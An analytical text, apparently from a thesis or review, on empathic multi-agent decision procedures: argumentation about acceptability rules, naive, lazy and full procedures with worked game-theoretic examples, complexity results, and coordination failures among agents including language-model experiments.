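For the companion paper, Kampik and colleagues built working agents with Jason, an interpreter for a language in which programmers describe agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. In their advertising example, the provider's agent is the "persuader" and the user's agent is the "mitigator". The vodka advertisement is worth 3 to the provider and −100 to the user, and the university advertisement 1 and 10. The exchange runs as follows:

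1. The persuader sends its utilities to the mitigator.
2. The mitigator sends back the user's utilities.
3. Each agent works out separately which advertisement the persuader should show.
4. The persuader sends its answer as a proposal.
5. The mitigator compares the proposal with its own answer. If they match, it approves and the persuader shows the advertisement. If they differ, it disapproves and ends the session.

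In step 3, both agents find a conflict: the persuader would do best with the vodka advertisement and the user with the university advertisement. No rule lets the persuader choose its preferred option. Under the lazy procedure, the agents then choose the option with the highest shared utility, the university advertisement. The proposal matches this option, and the mitigator approves it.

Each rule in this prototype names two advertisements and makes the first acceptable even if the user would have preferred the second. One rule permits a university advertisement when the user would rather see one for a community college, and another permits the reverse. An agent in a conflict may pursue its own favourite only if a rule permits it, whereas at the concert everything is acceptable unless a rule bans it. An agent with no such permissions would always serve the group in a conflict, even when it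 would lose a lot of utility by doing so, which is the problem that the rules were supposed to solve.

Problems arise when the agents hold different rules. Suppose the persuader has an extra rule that permits the vodka advertisement even if the user would prefer the university one. The persuader proposes vodka, but the mitigator, which lacks the rule, expects the university. In the basic version, the mitigator then cancels the session, and both sides lose an advertisement that would have benefited them. Kampik and colleagues therefore let the agents argue about the rule first.

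### Arguing about a rule

They use abstract argumentation, a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Which arguments can be accepted depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the arguments' content.

The prototype represents the disputed rule as an argument. The mitigator rejects the vodka proposal and attaches an attack on the rule, labelled "Alcoholic". Nothing attacks that objection, so it is accepted and the rule is rejected. The persuader deletes the rule, recalculates and proposes the university advertisement, which the mitigator can accept. The code supports only one such round.

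Longer disputes need a definition of which arguments win, and the theory offers several. Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, collect the standard ones. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends them all. Three kinds of winning set, or "extension", matter here:

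- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that cannot take in any more arguments and remain admissible.
- The *grounded* extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds every argument that the set now defends.
- The *maximal ideal* extension is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension.

*Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) notes that a dispute can have several preferred extensions but always has exactly one grounded and one ideal extension. *AFRA* (2018), a paper on arguments that attack other attacks, states that the ideal extension contains everything in the grounded one and sometimes more. Kampik and colleagues want a single answer so that both agents get the same rules. They also want to discard an argument only if a surviving argument defeats it or if its status is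 ambiguous.

Their first example shows why preferred extensions are unsuitable. The persuader has a rule that permits a steak advertisement ($a_1$). The mitigator objects that the advertisement is too unhealthy ($b_1$), and the persuader replies that it is healthy enough ($c_1$). The mitigator stands by its objection, so $b_1$ and $c_1$ attack each other. This gives two preferred extensions, $\{b_1\}$ and $\{a_1, c_1\}$, and the agents could pick different ones. The grounded and maximal ideal extensions are both empty, so the agents drop the rule under either.

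The second example is meant to show that the grounded extension discards too much. It begins with the same rule ($a_2$) and the same objection ($b_2$). The persuader replies that the advertisement shows quality meat ($c_2$), the mitigator objects that the user prefers sweets ($d_2$), and the persuader answers that this preference does not matter ($e_2$). Each argument attacks the one before it. The mitigator then uses $d_2$ to attack $e_2$, but the paper's list of attacks omits this attack and includes one by $b_2$ on $d_2$.

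The example fails because it omits an attack on $e_2$. Since nothing attacks $e_2$, the grounded extension starts with it. $e_2$ defeats $d_2$ and so defends $c_2$, which defeats $b_2$ and so defends the rule. The rule therefore belongs to all three kinds of extension.

If $d_2$ also attacks $e_2$, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension has nowhere to start and stays empty. The set $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ is still admissible, because $c_2$ answers $b_2$ and $e_2$ answers $d_2$. Neither of the mitigator's arguments belongs to any admissible set. Only $c_2$ could defend $d_2$ against $b_2$, but $d_2$ attacks $c_2$. Likewise, only $d_2$ could defend $b_2$ against $c_2$, but $b_2$ attacks $d_2$. So $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ is the only preferred extension, and therefore also the maximal ideal one, as Kampik and colleagues report:

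| | Preferred | Grounded | Maximal ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First example** | $\{b_1\}$ and $\{a_1, c_1\}$ | empty | empty |
| **Second example, as printed** | $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ | $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ | $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ |
| **Second example, with $d_2$ attacking $e_2$** | $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ | empty | $\{a_2, c_2, e_2\}$ |

The repaired example also needs $b_2$ to attack $d_2$, an attack that neither agent makes in the dialogue. Without it, $\{b_2, d_2\}$ is a second preferred extension that shares nothing with the first, and the maximal ideal extension is also empty. The two kinds of extension do differ, but the example shows this only if the mitigator's argument about health attacks its own argument about sweets. That attack at least makes sense, since an agent that rejects steak as unhealthy is in a weak position to argue for sweets.

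### What happens in a stalemate

Kampik and Nieves later found a drawback in the maximal ideal extension: an accepted argument can stop being accepted because of new arguments that are themselves rejected. They give the example of a consultant who recommends launching a product and then gathers opinions from managers. The opinions attack one another in a circle, and one of them also attacks the recommendation. As a result, neither the recommendation nor any of the opinions is accepted. This is inconsistent by the standards of economic rationality, because the consultant has switched from preferring to launch to preferring not to launch without accepting any new reason. Kampik and Nieves warn that one agent could use such a circle to change another's preferences unnoticed.

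The first steak example has the same flaw. The rule stands when it is the only argument, but once the objection and the reply are added, they cancel each other out and the rule no longer stands.

This problem is hard to fix. Kampik and Nieves prove that it disappears for most definitions of a winning set if new arguments do not form circles of attacks and are not attacked, directly or indirectly, by arguments in a circle. But when two agents each stand by their view, their arguments already form a circle, so this condition would exclude ordinary disagreement. Another definition, called CF2, avoids the problem in a weaker sense. But it can return several winning sets, in which case the empathic agents would again lack a single answer.

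In the prototype the flaw does little harm, because the rules are permissions. If a dispute about one ends in a stalemate, the persuader loses the permission and goes back to maximising shared utility, which is the cautious result. But a stalemate over a prohibition would lift it. If A claimed that its ban from the Stravinsky venue had expired, B denied it, and neither could prove the point, the ban would be discarded along with both claims, and A would be free to go. A designer who wants agents to argue about prohibitions needs a different default.

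### Who writes the rules

Most of this design's moral content is in the rules. In the advertising prototype, adding one permission changes the result from an advertisement worth 10 to the user to one worth −100, although every utility stays the same. A persuader with a permission for every case would behave like a selfish agent. Kampik and colleagues say that agents derive their acceptability functions from the utility functions and the shared values, but they give no method. They consider the functions "domain-specific" and say there is no generic logic to describe.

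That reply is fair for some rules, since A could not learn from any general theory that a venue has banned it. The vodka rule is harder to excuse this way because it determines how far a company may profit at a user's expense, a question that comes up in every domain where their interests diverge. In the prototype, the persuader holds the rule "for unknown reasons", which leaves the question open.

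Argumentation doesn't fill the gap, because it ignores the content of the arguments. In the second steak example, the persuader's bare assertion that the user's preference does not matter helps to save the rule. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address the internal structure of arguments.

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) address who should decide on a machine's moral principles by letting several parties supply norms. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to alert the police. Under the family's norms, telling the parents is enough, while the manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy and the law's norms require a call to the police. The dispute has two preferred extensions, one for calling and one against. Liao and colleagues choose between them with a ranking of values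 in which legality comes first and health last, rather than discarding what is ambiguous. The house calls the police under one way of comparing sets of values, but the two extensions tie under another. This approach gives more people a say in the norms, but somebody still has to supply the ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume is given, and the method of comparison.

Alcaraz points out that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the exceptions to a norm, and the exceptions to those exceptions, can be even harder. The thesis offers an algorithm that could do some of this work by learning the exceptions from records of behaviour. It presents them as a graph of arguments, but it must be given the norm first.

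## The naive, lazy and full decision procedures

Comparable utilities, an aggregation function and a set of rules don't determine what an agent does, because the rules usually allow several joint actions and the agent controls only its own part of each. Kampik and colleagues offer three procedures for choosing that part, which they call naive, lazy and full. Each agent knows all the utility functions and rules, runs its procedure separately, and acts without waiting to see what the others do. The results below use the product as the aggregation function, as Kampik and colleagues do in their examples. A's ban from the Stravinsky venue applies only where the text mentions it.

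### The naive procedure

1. The agent finds the joint action with the highest utility for itself.
2. If the rules allow that joint action, the agent plays its own part of it.
3. If the rules forbid it, the agent plays its own part of the allowed joint action with the highest shared utility.

At the bottleneck, A most prefers "A drives, B waits". The rules forbid only the crash and the standoff, so A drives. B reasons the same way and drives too, and they crash. The rule against crashing does not prevent this because each agent applies it only to the joint action it has in mind, not to the combination that results. At the concert, A goes to Bach and B goes to Mozart, so each spends the evening alone and gets a utility of 1.

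Kampik and colleagues present this procedure as a first attempt. They say it fails when the agents' favourites conflict, the rules allow them anyway, and acting on them leaves the agents worse off than the best shared outcome would.

The paper is ambiguous about step 1. By its definition, an agent whose favourite breaks a rule goes straight to the joint action with the highest shared utility. In the worked examples, however, the procedure receives utility functions that already leave out the forbidden joint actions, so the agent would move to its next favourite and never reach step 3. If a rule stopped A and B from attending Bach together, A would aim for Mozart together under the definition (a product of 12) and for Stravinsky together under the other reading (worth 5 to A). The rules in the two examples allow every agent's favourite, so the results above hold under both readings.

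### The lazy procedure

A lazy agent first checks what would happen if everyone acted naively:

1. The agent finds every agent's favourite among the allowed joint actions.
2. It works out the result if each agent played its part of its own favourite.
3. If the agents share a favourite and would reach it this way, the agent plays its part of that.
4. Otherwise, it plays its part of the allowed joint action with the highest shared utility.

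In the bottleneck example, the agents predict a crash in step 2. The product of their utilities is 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A waits and B drives, for utilities of 0.9 and 1. In the concert example, the agents predict in step 2 that each will sit alone. Going to Mozart together has the highest product, so they both do that and get utilities of 3 and 4.

The procedure is "lazy" because it considers only the agents' own favourite joint actions and the one with the highest shared utility. Kampik and colleagues say in prose that an agent gives up its favourite if pursuing it would bring less than the best shared outcome, but their pseudo-code is stricter and keeps a favourite only if all the agents share it. An allowed joint action that is best for every agent also has the highest sum of utilities, and the highest product if no utility is negative. Ties aside, a lazy agent that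 follows the pseudo-code therefore always chooses the allowed joint action with the highest shared utility, and gives its own utility no extra weight.

In the companion paper on argumentation, Kampik and colleagues define a different lazy procedure, in which an agent in a conflict plays its own favourite whenever the rules permit it. This suits the advertising prototype, where only the provider's agent acts. At the bottleneck, it would cause the same crash as the naive procedure, because the rules allow both vehicles' favourites. They leave games with several acting agents out of that paper, but suggest that such agents could add a safeguard, such as minimising the largest possible loss. At the bottleneck, this safeguard would make both vehicles wait forever, because driving risks a crash and waiting does not.

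### The full procedure

1. The agent strikes out every joint action that the rules forbid.
2. It lists the Nash equilibria among the rest.
3. It picks the equilibrium with the highest shared utility, using a fixed order to break ties.
4. If there is no equilibrium, it picks the joint action with the highest shared utility instead.
5. It plays its own part of whatever it has picked.

The bottleneck has two equilibria, with products of 0.8 and 0.9, so A waits and B drives, as under the lazy procedure. The two procedures agree here because the joint action with the highest shared utility is an equilibrium.

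At the concert it is not. The table shows what each agent would get from its best alternative if the other stayed put:

| | Utilities (A, B) | A's best alternative | B's best alternative | Equilibrium? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | 6, 1.1 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 6.6 |
| **Both go to Stravinsky** | 5, 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| **Both go to Mozart** | 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | No | 12 |

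A would get 4 by leaving the Mozart plan to hear Stravinsky alone, instead of 3 by keeping to it, so Mozart is ruled out. Of the remaining options, Bach and Stravinsky, Stravinsky has the higher product of utilities. Both agents go to hear Stravinsky and get 5 and 2.

### What stability costs

In the concert game, the lazy procedure reaches a product of 12 and the full procedure a product of 10. The lazy procedure can never reach a lower product than the full one, because it searches all the allowed joint actions, while the full procedure searches only the equilibria if there are any. Switching from lazy to full also can't benefit every agent at once, since a joint action that was better for everyone would have a higher shared utility, and the lazy procedure would already have chosen it. Here A gains 2 from the switch and B loses 2.

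In return, the agents get a plan that enforces itself, in the sense that no agent gains by leaving it alone. The Mozart plan depends on A keeping to it. If A slips away to Stravinsky, A gains 1, B loses 3, and the product falls from 12 to 4. Suppose A keeps to the plan with probability $p$. The expected product is then

$$12p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 8p,$$

which is above the 10 from Stravinsky only if $p$ is more than 3/4. B, looking only at its own utility, would take the risk much sooner. B expects $1 + 3p$ from the Mozart plan and 2 from the Stravinsky plan, so a probability above 1/3 is enough.

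When the full procedure finds an equilibrium, each agent also gets at least as much utility as it can guarantee itself, because an agent that got less would have a reason to change its action. A can guarantee itself 4 by going to Stravinsky, whatever B does, but the lazy procedure gives it only 3.

Empathic agents may not need this protection, though. The equilibrium test uses each agent's own utility, so it shows what a selfish A would do. If A cared about the product, it would have no reason to leave the Mozart plan. More generally, if every agent's goal is the shared utility, any joint action that maximises it is an equilibrium of the resulting game. If all agents are empathic and built alike, as Kampik and colleagues assume, the danger that the full procedure guards against should not arise. The procedure makes more sense as protection against partners who may be less empathic than expected.

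The insurance can greatly reduce the agents' utilities in a social dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Suppose two agents share a network connection, and each can send data at a moderate rate or flood the line. If both are moderate, each gets 3. If both flood, each gets 1. If only one floods, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by flooding whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to flood. The full procedure therefore chooses flooding, where the product of the utilities is 1, over moderate sending, where it is 9. Two empathic agents using it behave exactly as two selfish ones would, while two lazy agents both send at the moderate rate. This failure to cooperate is probably the full procedure's most serious weakness, since sharing a resource is just the kind of situation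 that calls for an empathic agent.

A rule can fix the plan by forbidding the joint actions in which only one agent floods. Two joint actions remain, and both count as equilibria because neither agent can deviate on its own without breaking the rule. The full procedure picks the moderate one. But this plan is self-enforcing only among agents that obey the rule. A concert venue can turn A away at the door, but a rule that exists only in the agents' own code holds only as long as they run that code.

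In large games, the full procedure can give much lower payoffs than the lazy one. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) studies games with many players, two actions each, and payoffs drawn independently from one distribution. For the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0, its formulas give an average payoff of about 1.18 per player at the best joint action and about 0.56 at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each player has the better of its own two payoffs given what the others do, but the definition doesn't favour joint actions that are good for the others. Choosing the best equilibrium hardly helps, because all equilibria have the same average payoff in the limit of many players. With the sum as the aggregation function, full agents would therefore get less than half as much as lazy agents in such a game. But random payoffs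 are an unfavourable case for the full procedure, and at the bottleneck it does as well as the lazy one.

### The published example with the ban

Kampik and colleagues present the concert, with A banned from the Stravinsky venue, as an example in which the three procedures give different results. They report that naive agents go separately, one to Bach and one to Mozart, while lazy agents go to Mozart together and full agents go to Bach together. The result for full agents does not follow from the ban as they state it.

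Under the stated ban, Mozart together and Bach together are both equilibria. In every other remaining joint action, the agents are apart and at least one would gain by joining the other. The full procedure compares the products, 12 for Mozart and 6.6 for Bach, and picks Mozart, as the lazy procedure does.

The reported result comes from the slip in the preprint, where Kampik and colleagues removed B's Stravinsky option instead of A's. Their printed functions amount to this table:

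| | B: Bach | B: Stravinsky | B: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Bach** | 6, 1.1 | null | 1, 1 |
| **A: Stravinsky** | 4, 1 | null | 4, 1 |
| **A: Mozart** | 1, 1 | null | 3, 4 |

Here A still gains by leaving Mozart for Stravinsky, so Mozart together is not an equilibrium. The two equilibria are Bach together, with a product of 6.6, and A at Stravinsky with B at Mozart, with a product of 4. In the second, neither gains by moving, because A would fall from 4 to 3 by joining B, and B gets 1 whether it stays or switches to Bach. The full procedure picks Bach together because it has the higher product. The slip does not change the lazy result, because Mozart together has the highest product in both tables.

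With the ban as stated, the lazy and full procedures give the same result in this example. Dropping the ban restores the difference, and the full procedure then results in Stravinsky. Banning B instead of A also restores it, and makes the printed table and the reported result of Bach correct. The error doesn't affect the procedures themselves, but it makes the full procedure's result look much worse for B than it is in this game, where B gets 4 rather than 1.1 under the stated ban.

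### Three versions of the full procedure

The steps above follow the pseudo-code in the 2019 chapter. Kampik and colleagues have published two other descriptions of a full agent, but neither is equivalent to that pseudo-code.

In the argumentation paper, a full agent that cannot have its favourite joint action considers the one it likes next best and repeats the checks for conflict and acceptability. The 2019 chapter describes the same search in the text before its pseudo-code. But Kampik and colleagues define the conflict check only for favourites, and they do not say what it should compare for lower-ranked joint actions.

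Suppose each agent stops at the first joint action that is the other agent's favourite, and no rule lets it stop sooner. A works down from Bach and stops at Mozart, which is B's favourite. B works down from Mozart and stops at Bach, which is A's favourite. Each gives way to the other, so they go to different concerts and get a utility of 1 each. Likewise, both vehicles wait at the bottleneck. If a rule instead lets each agent keep its favourite despite the conflict, the search ends at once and gives the same result as the naive procedure.

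The search works better if both agents extend their lists one option at a time until the lists overlap. Without the ban, A's two favourite outcomes are Bach together and Stravinsky together, and B's are Mozart together and Stravinsky together, so the lists overlap at Stravinsky together. At the bottleneck, both lists contain both ways of passing after the second step, and shared utility can break the tie. This procedure would be reasonable, but it is a reconstruction that goes beyond the published description.

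The doctoral summary gives yet another version. There, Kampik has agents in a conflict choose the acceptable equilibrium with the highest utility for themselves, and maximise shared utility only if there is none. Without the ban, the equilibria are Bach and Stravinsky. A prefers Bach (6 against 5) and B prefers Stravinsky (2 against 1.1). With the ban, they are Bach and Mozart, and the agents again prefer different ones. At the bottleneck, each vehicle prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first:

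| What a full agent looks for | Bottleneck | Concert without the ban | Concert with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The equilibrium with the highest shared utility** | A waits, B drives (0.9, 1) | Both go to Stravinsky (5, 2) | Both go to Mozart (3, 4) |
| **The first option on its own list that is the other's favourite** | Both wait (0, 0) | A goes to Mozart, B to Bach (1, 1) | A goes to Mozart, B to Bach (1, 1) |
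| **The equilibrium that is best for itself** | Both drive (−∞, −∞) | A goes to Bach, B to Stravinsky (1, 1) | A goes to Bach, B to Mozart (1, 1) |

Kampik remarks that agents running the same deterministic algorithm can take the first entry in the list it returns, but this helps only if they all get the same list. In the doctoral summary's version, the list depends on whose utility the agent maximises, so the same code returns different results for A and B. The chapter's version avoids this because every agent ranks the equilibria by the same number. It is the only one of the three that handles both examples as published. From here on, "full" refers to this version.

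### Games without an equilibrium

The full procedure looks for pure equilibria, in which each agent settles on one action instead of choosing at random. Some games have no such equilibrium. Suppose A and B each choose one of two concerts, and A wants B's company but B would rather be alone. A gets a utility of 4 with B and 1 alone, while B gets 1 with A and 2 alone. No joint action is stable, because B gains by leaving when they are together and A gains by following when they are apart.

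The full procedure then falls back on the highest shared utility, as the lazy one does. The product of the agents' utilities is 4 if they are together and 2 if they are apart, so both go to the same concert, and the fixed tie-breaking order determines which one. B would still rather leave, so the full procedure doesn't protect against deviation in games where, under every plan, some agent would do better by deviating.

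The preprint has another slip in its fallback for full agents, which uses the original utilities instead of those that exclude forbidden joint actions. An agent implemented exactly as written could therefore choose something the rules forbid. The fallback for lazy agents uses the filtered utilities, and Kampik and colleagues presumably intended the same for full agents.

Random games without ties often have no pure equilibrium. Quattropani and Scarsini recount that, as the number of players grows, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of having none approaches $1/e$, or about 37%. The same limit holds for two players as their number of actions grows. But these results assume that the players' payoffs are independent. If the payoffs tend to rise and fall together, the number of equilibria grows without limit as the game gets larger.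 Empathic agents are meant for settings closer to this case, so they should need the fallback less often than the 37% suggests.

Allowing agents to choose at random would remove the gap, since John Nash proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. In the example, each agent would toss a coin, and their expected utilities would be 2.5 and 1.5. But such equilibria are hard to find in larger games. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) summarises known results showing that the general problem is intractable even for two players, and even if every payoff is 0 or 1. The full procedure would also need to find the best of these equilibria. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that even deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given total utility is NP-hard, including in symmetric two-player games. NP-hard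 problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### What the procedures cost to run

With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ joint actions. The bottleneck example has 4 and the concert example has 9. Ten people choosing among three concerts have 59,049, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Kampik and colleagues did not analyze how much computation the procedures need, leaving that to later work. Kampik's JavaScript prototype can run all three procedures but handles only two agents.

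They do say that lazy agents save time by skipping joint actions that are neither an agent's favourite nor best for the group. If the utilities are given as a plain table, the saving is small. To find the highest shared utility, an agent has to read all $n$ utilities for every joint action, which is $n \times m^n$ numbers. To find the equilibria, it can mark each agent's best reply to every combination of the others' actions in a second pass through the table. A joint action is an equilibrium if every agent's action in it is marked. The full procedure therefore takes roughly twice as long as the lazy one, and both become impractical at about the same number of agents. A naive agent reads only its own utilities, as long as the rules allow its favourite, but that is still $m^n$ numbers.

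Utilities can sometimes be described more compactly than in a full table. A driver cares mainly about nearby vehicles, so the description needn't cover every vehicle in the city. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) shows that finding a pure equilibrium is easy given the full table, but that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when the game is given in such a compact form, even if each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The problem becomes tractable if, in addition, the network of who affects whom is close to a tree. A single line of vehicles, each affected only by the one ahead and the one behind, would qualify, but a dense grid of city streets generally would not. In the tractable cases, Gottlob and colleagues can also find an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. A full agent needs more than this, because several such equilibria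 can exist with different shared utilities.

Compact games are also where the lazy procedure can save a lot of computation. In *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) compared the two search problems in networks of agents with two actions each. Every agent plays a separate game with each neighbour but has to use the same action in all of them, and the shared utility is the sum of all agents' payoffs across these games.

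In pure-coordination games, neighbours want to choose the same action, like people who would rather attend a concert together. A lazy agent needs the joint action with the highest total utility, which can be found quickly because the problem reduces to splitting a network into two parts so that the cut links have the smallest total weight. A full agent needs the best equilibrium, which is NP-hard to find even in a simple case with two groups of agents that favour different actions. The exceptions are cases in which everyone prefers the same action or agents get nothing from matching on the action they like less.

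In anti-coordination games, neighbours want to do different things. At the bottleneck, for example, one vehicle should drive and the other should wait. Both problems are NP-hard in these games, so the lazy procedure's advantage holds for meeting friends but not, in general, for traffic. These are worst-case results, so a particular junction with a handful of vehicles may still be easy to solve.

### Choosing a procedure

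The naive procedure is adequate if the rules already determine who gives way. Suppose a road sign gives B priority, so the rules forbid the crash, the standoff and A going first. The only joint action left is for A to wait while B goes, and both agents can do this without knowing each other's utilities. The other procedures give the same result here but need more information.

Where the rules leave a choice between lazy and full, it depends mostly on whether the agents will keep to a plan that lowers their own utility. In a factory where one company controls every machine, they will, and the lazy procedure gives the higher shared utility. If the agents belong to different owners who could change the code, the full procedure is safer, provided that the game has an equilibrium and is not a social dilemma. With two agents, computing time hardly matters, since even a hundred actions each make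 only 10,000 joint actions. A designer can therefore run both procedures in advance and see how much shared utility would be lost for stability. If the procedures agree, as at the bottleneck, either will do. If they don't, the designer may be able to remove the temptation to abandon the plan, as the Stravinsky ban does for A.

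## Why well-meaning agents can pick mismatched actions

Two lazy agents meet at the Mozart concert because each separately computes the same plan. But even agents that care about each other can pick mismatched actions, which belong to different joint plans and together serve nobody well.

### Concern for others without a common plan

Suppose A is not banned from the Stravinsky venue, and each agent cares only about the other. A goes to Mozart because B would most like them to be there together, and B goes to Bach because that is what A would most like. Each ends up alone with a utility of 1, the same as if both had selfishly gone to their own favourites. At the bottleneck, both vehicles wait forever because each gives way to the other.

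When each agent pursues the other's utility, choosing Mozart together also becomes an equilibrium, because A no longer gains by switching to Stravinsky. The agents then have three equilibria (Bach, Stravinsky and Mozart) instead of two, and still no way to ensure that they pick the same one.

Agents that take both utilities into account can fail in the same way if they use different formulas or procedures. In this table, agents multiply the utilities unless it says otherwise:

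| A | B | A goes to | B goes to | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Selfish | Bach | Mozart | 1, 1 |
| **Cares only about B** | Cares only about A | Mozart | Bach | 1, 1 |
| **Lazy, adds utilities** | Lazy | Bach | Mozart | 1, 1 |
| **Lazy** | Full | Mozart | Stravinsky | 1, 1 |
| **Full** | Lazy | Stravinsky | Mozart | 4, 1 |

In the last row, A does well only because it enjoys Stravinsky alone.

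Even a small difference between two agents can lead them to mismatched actions. With the constant-elasticity formula, an agent with an exponent of 0.95 chooses Bach and an agent with an exponent of 0.9 chooses Mozart. Two agents that both add utilities can also choose differently if their figures differ. If B estimates A's utility for going to Bach together at 5.8 instead of 6, B's total for Bach falls to 6.9. The other two meetings each total 7, so B goes elsewhere while A goes to Bach.

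In other games, differences between agents' methods do less harm. At the bottleneck, the sum, the product and the minimum all lead to the same actions, as do the lazy and full procedures, so any mixture of such agents gets through. A designer who expects unfamiliar partners can check in advance whether the likely formulas agree.

### Ties and the fixed order

Even agents that use the same formula and figures can pick mismatched actions if two plans are equally good. Suppose the Bach concert is cancelled and both agents are lazy and add utilities. Going to Stravinsky together and going to Mozart together each give a total of 7. If each agent picks one at random, they go to different concerts half the time, and the expected total drops to 5.25. When two agents choose at random among $k$ equally good meeting places, the chance of a mismatch is $1 - 1/k$, so two people choosing among three stadium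 gates miss each other two times out of three.

Kampik and colleagues break such ties with a fixed order. Each agent sorts the tied joint actions in decreasing alphanumerical order and plays its part of the first one. Stravinsky comes after Mozart in the alphabet, so both agents go to Stravinsky. Kampik and colleagues also considered a random choice, but the agents would then need an extra protocol to agree on the result.

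The order ranks joint actions, so it can give the agents different roles. If two vehicles at the bottleneck are equally fast, "A waits, B drives" comes before "A drives, B waits", so B goes first. The vehicles must agree on which of them is A, because both would wait if each treated itself as A.

The agents also need the same names for the options. An agent that calls the stadium gates East, North and South goes to the south gate. An agent that uses the Swedish names, Öst, Norr and Söder, goes to the east gate, because Ö is the last letter of the Swedish alphabet. The agents may also be sorting different lists unless they share a procedure, a formula and a table of utilities. The JavaScript prototype assumes that the specifications given to the agents are consistent. This is reasonable in a factory with one designer, and the fixed order has almost no downside there.

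Distinct labels can help agents choose different actions when they need to, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. At the last decision, nine jobs remained, and the larger server could complete six and the smaller one two. Once agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 saw evidence that the larger server had recovered, all nine chose it, so they completed six jobs instead of eight. Ezaki and colleagues then gave agents numbers, with no instructions for using them. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had distinct numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared a number. Each agent was pursuing only its own job, but identical empathic agents without distinct labels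 would have the same difficulty spreading out.

### Normative disagreement

The mismatch between adding and multiplying is an example of normative disagreement, in which agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them all. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an uneven version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Going to Bach together is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, going to Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Three reasonable principles lead to three different choices. The sum is highest for Bach, and the minimum is highest for Stravinsky. The product is highest if the players toss a coin that both can see, which gives expected utilities of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

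Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents, then matched agents from separate training runs to see how agents with such principles interact. One of their algorithms learns to maximise a given welfare function (an aggregation function, in the terms used here) and to punish partners that stop cooperating. The agents played four repeated games. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin-collecting game, each have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents typically cooperated in them. In the other two, an uneven Bach or Stravinsky game and an uneven coin game, cooperation fell slightly when the partners had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones.

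The uneven coin game has shared coins, which the players must collect together, and private coins. Always taking the shared coins maximises the sum but benefits one player more. A welfare function that penalises inequality lets the other player take a private coin now and then. Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result, using whichever welfare function made the result look better:

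| One player (rows), the other (columns) | Sum | Penalises inequality | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players have different functions, the score is 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player has which function. This is probably because an agent maximising the sum can mistake its partner's private coins for defection and punish the partner. If the player with the smaller share maximises the sum, it takes no extra coins, so there is nothing to punish.

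The agents in the last row and column are "norm-adaptive". Each has a set of welfare functions, and if its partner seems to be following a different one, it draws again from its set before considering punishment. This raises the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 when one of the two players adapts. It works only if the two agents' sets share a welfare function, and a partner that doesn't adapt can exploit one that does.

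These are small two-player games, and Stastny and colleagues discarded training runs in which an agent meant to maximise the sum learned the equal outcome instead. Still, the result bears directly on empathic agents, because the players followed impartial principles and knew each other's rewards, but this knowledge did not prevent mismatched actions. Empathic agents that act only once would be worse off, since norm-adaptive agents need repeated play to notice the disagreement.

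*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for cooperation between language models, includes a similar problem. In a simplified version of its board, two players border the same neutral province and only one can have it. Both peaceful divisions are equilibria, and neither can be improved for everyone, but each player prefers a different one, so they have to negotiate.

### Talking first and taking turns

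The concert problem disappears if one agent moves first and the other can see what it did. Wherever A goes, B does best by joining it, whether B considers only itself, adds the utilities or multiplies them. If B goes first, A also joins it as long as A adds or multiplies, although a selfish A would leave B alone at Mozart. The agents no longer need a common formula to meet, but the first mover's formula decides where. They meet at Bach if A moves first and adds, and at Mozart if B moves first and multiplies. Someone still has to decide who goes first, and this solution is unavailable in Kampik and colleagues' setting because they assume that the agents act simultaneously.

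In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested turn-taking with the "dining philosophers", a standard problem in computing. Five agents sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously, five language models got stuck in 25% to 90% of runs. When they acted in turn, three of the models never got stuck, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs, mainly because its agents kept waiting when their turns came.

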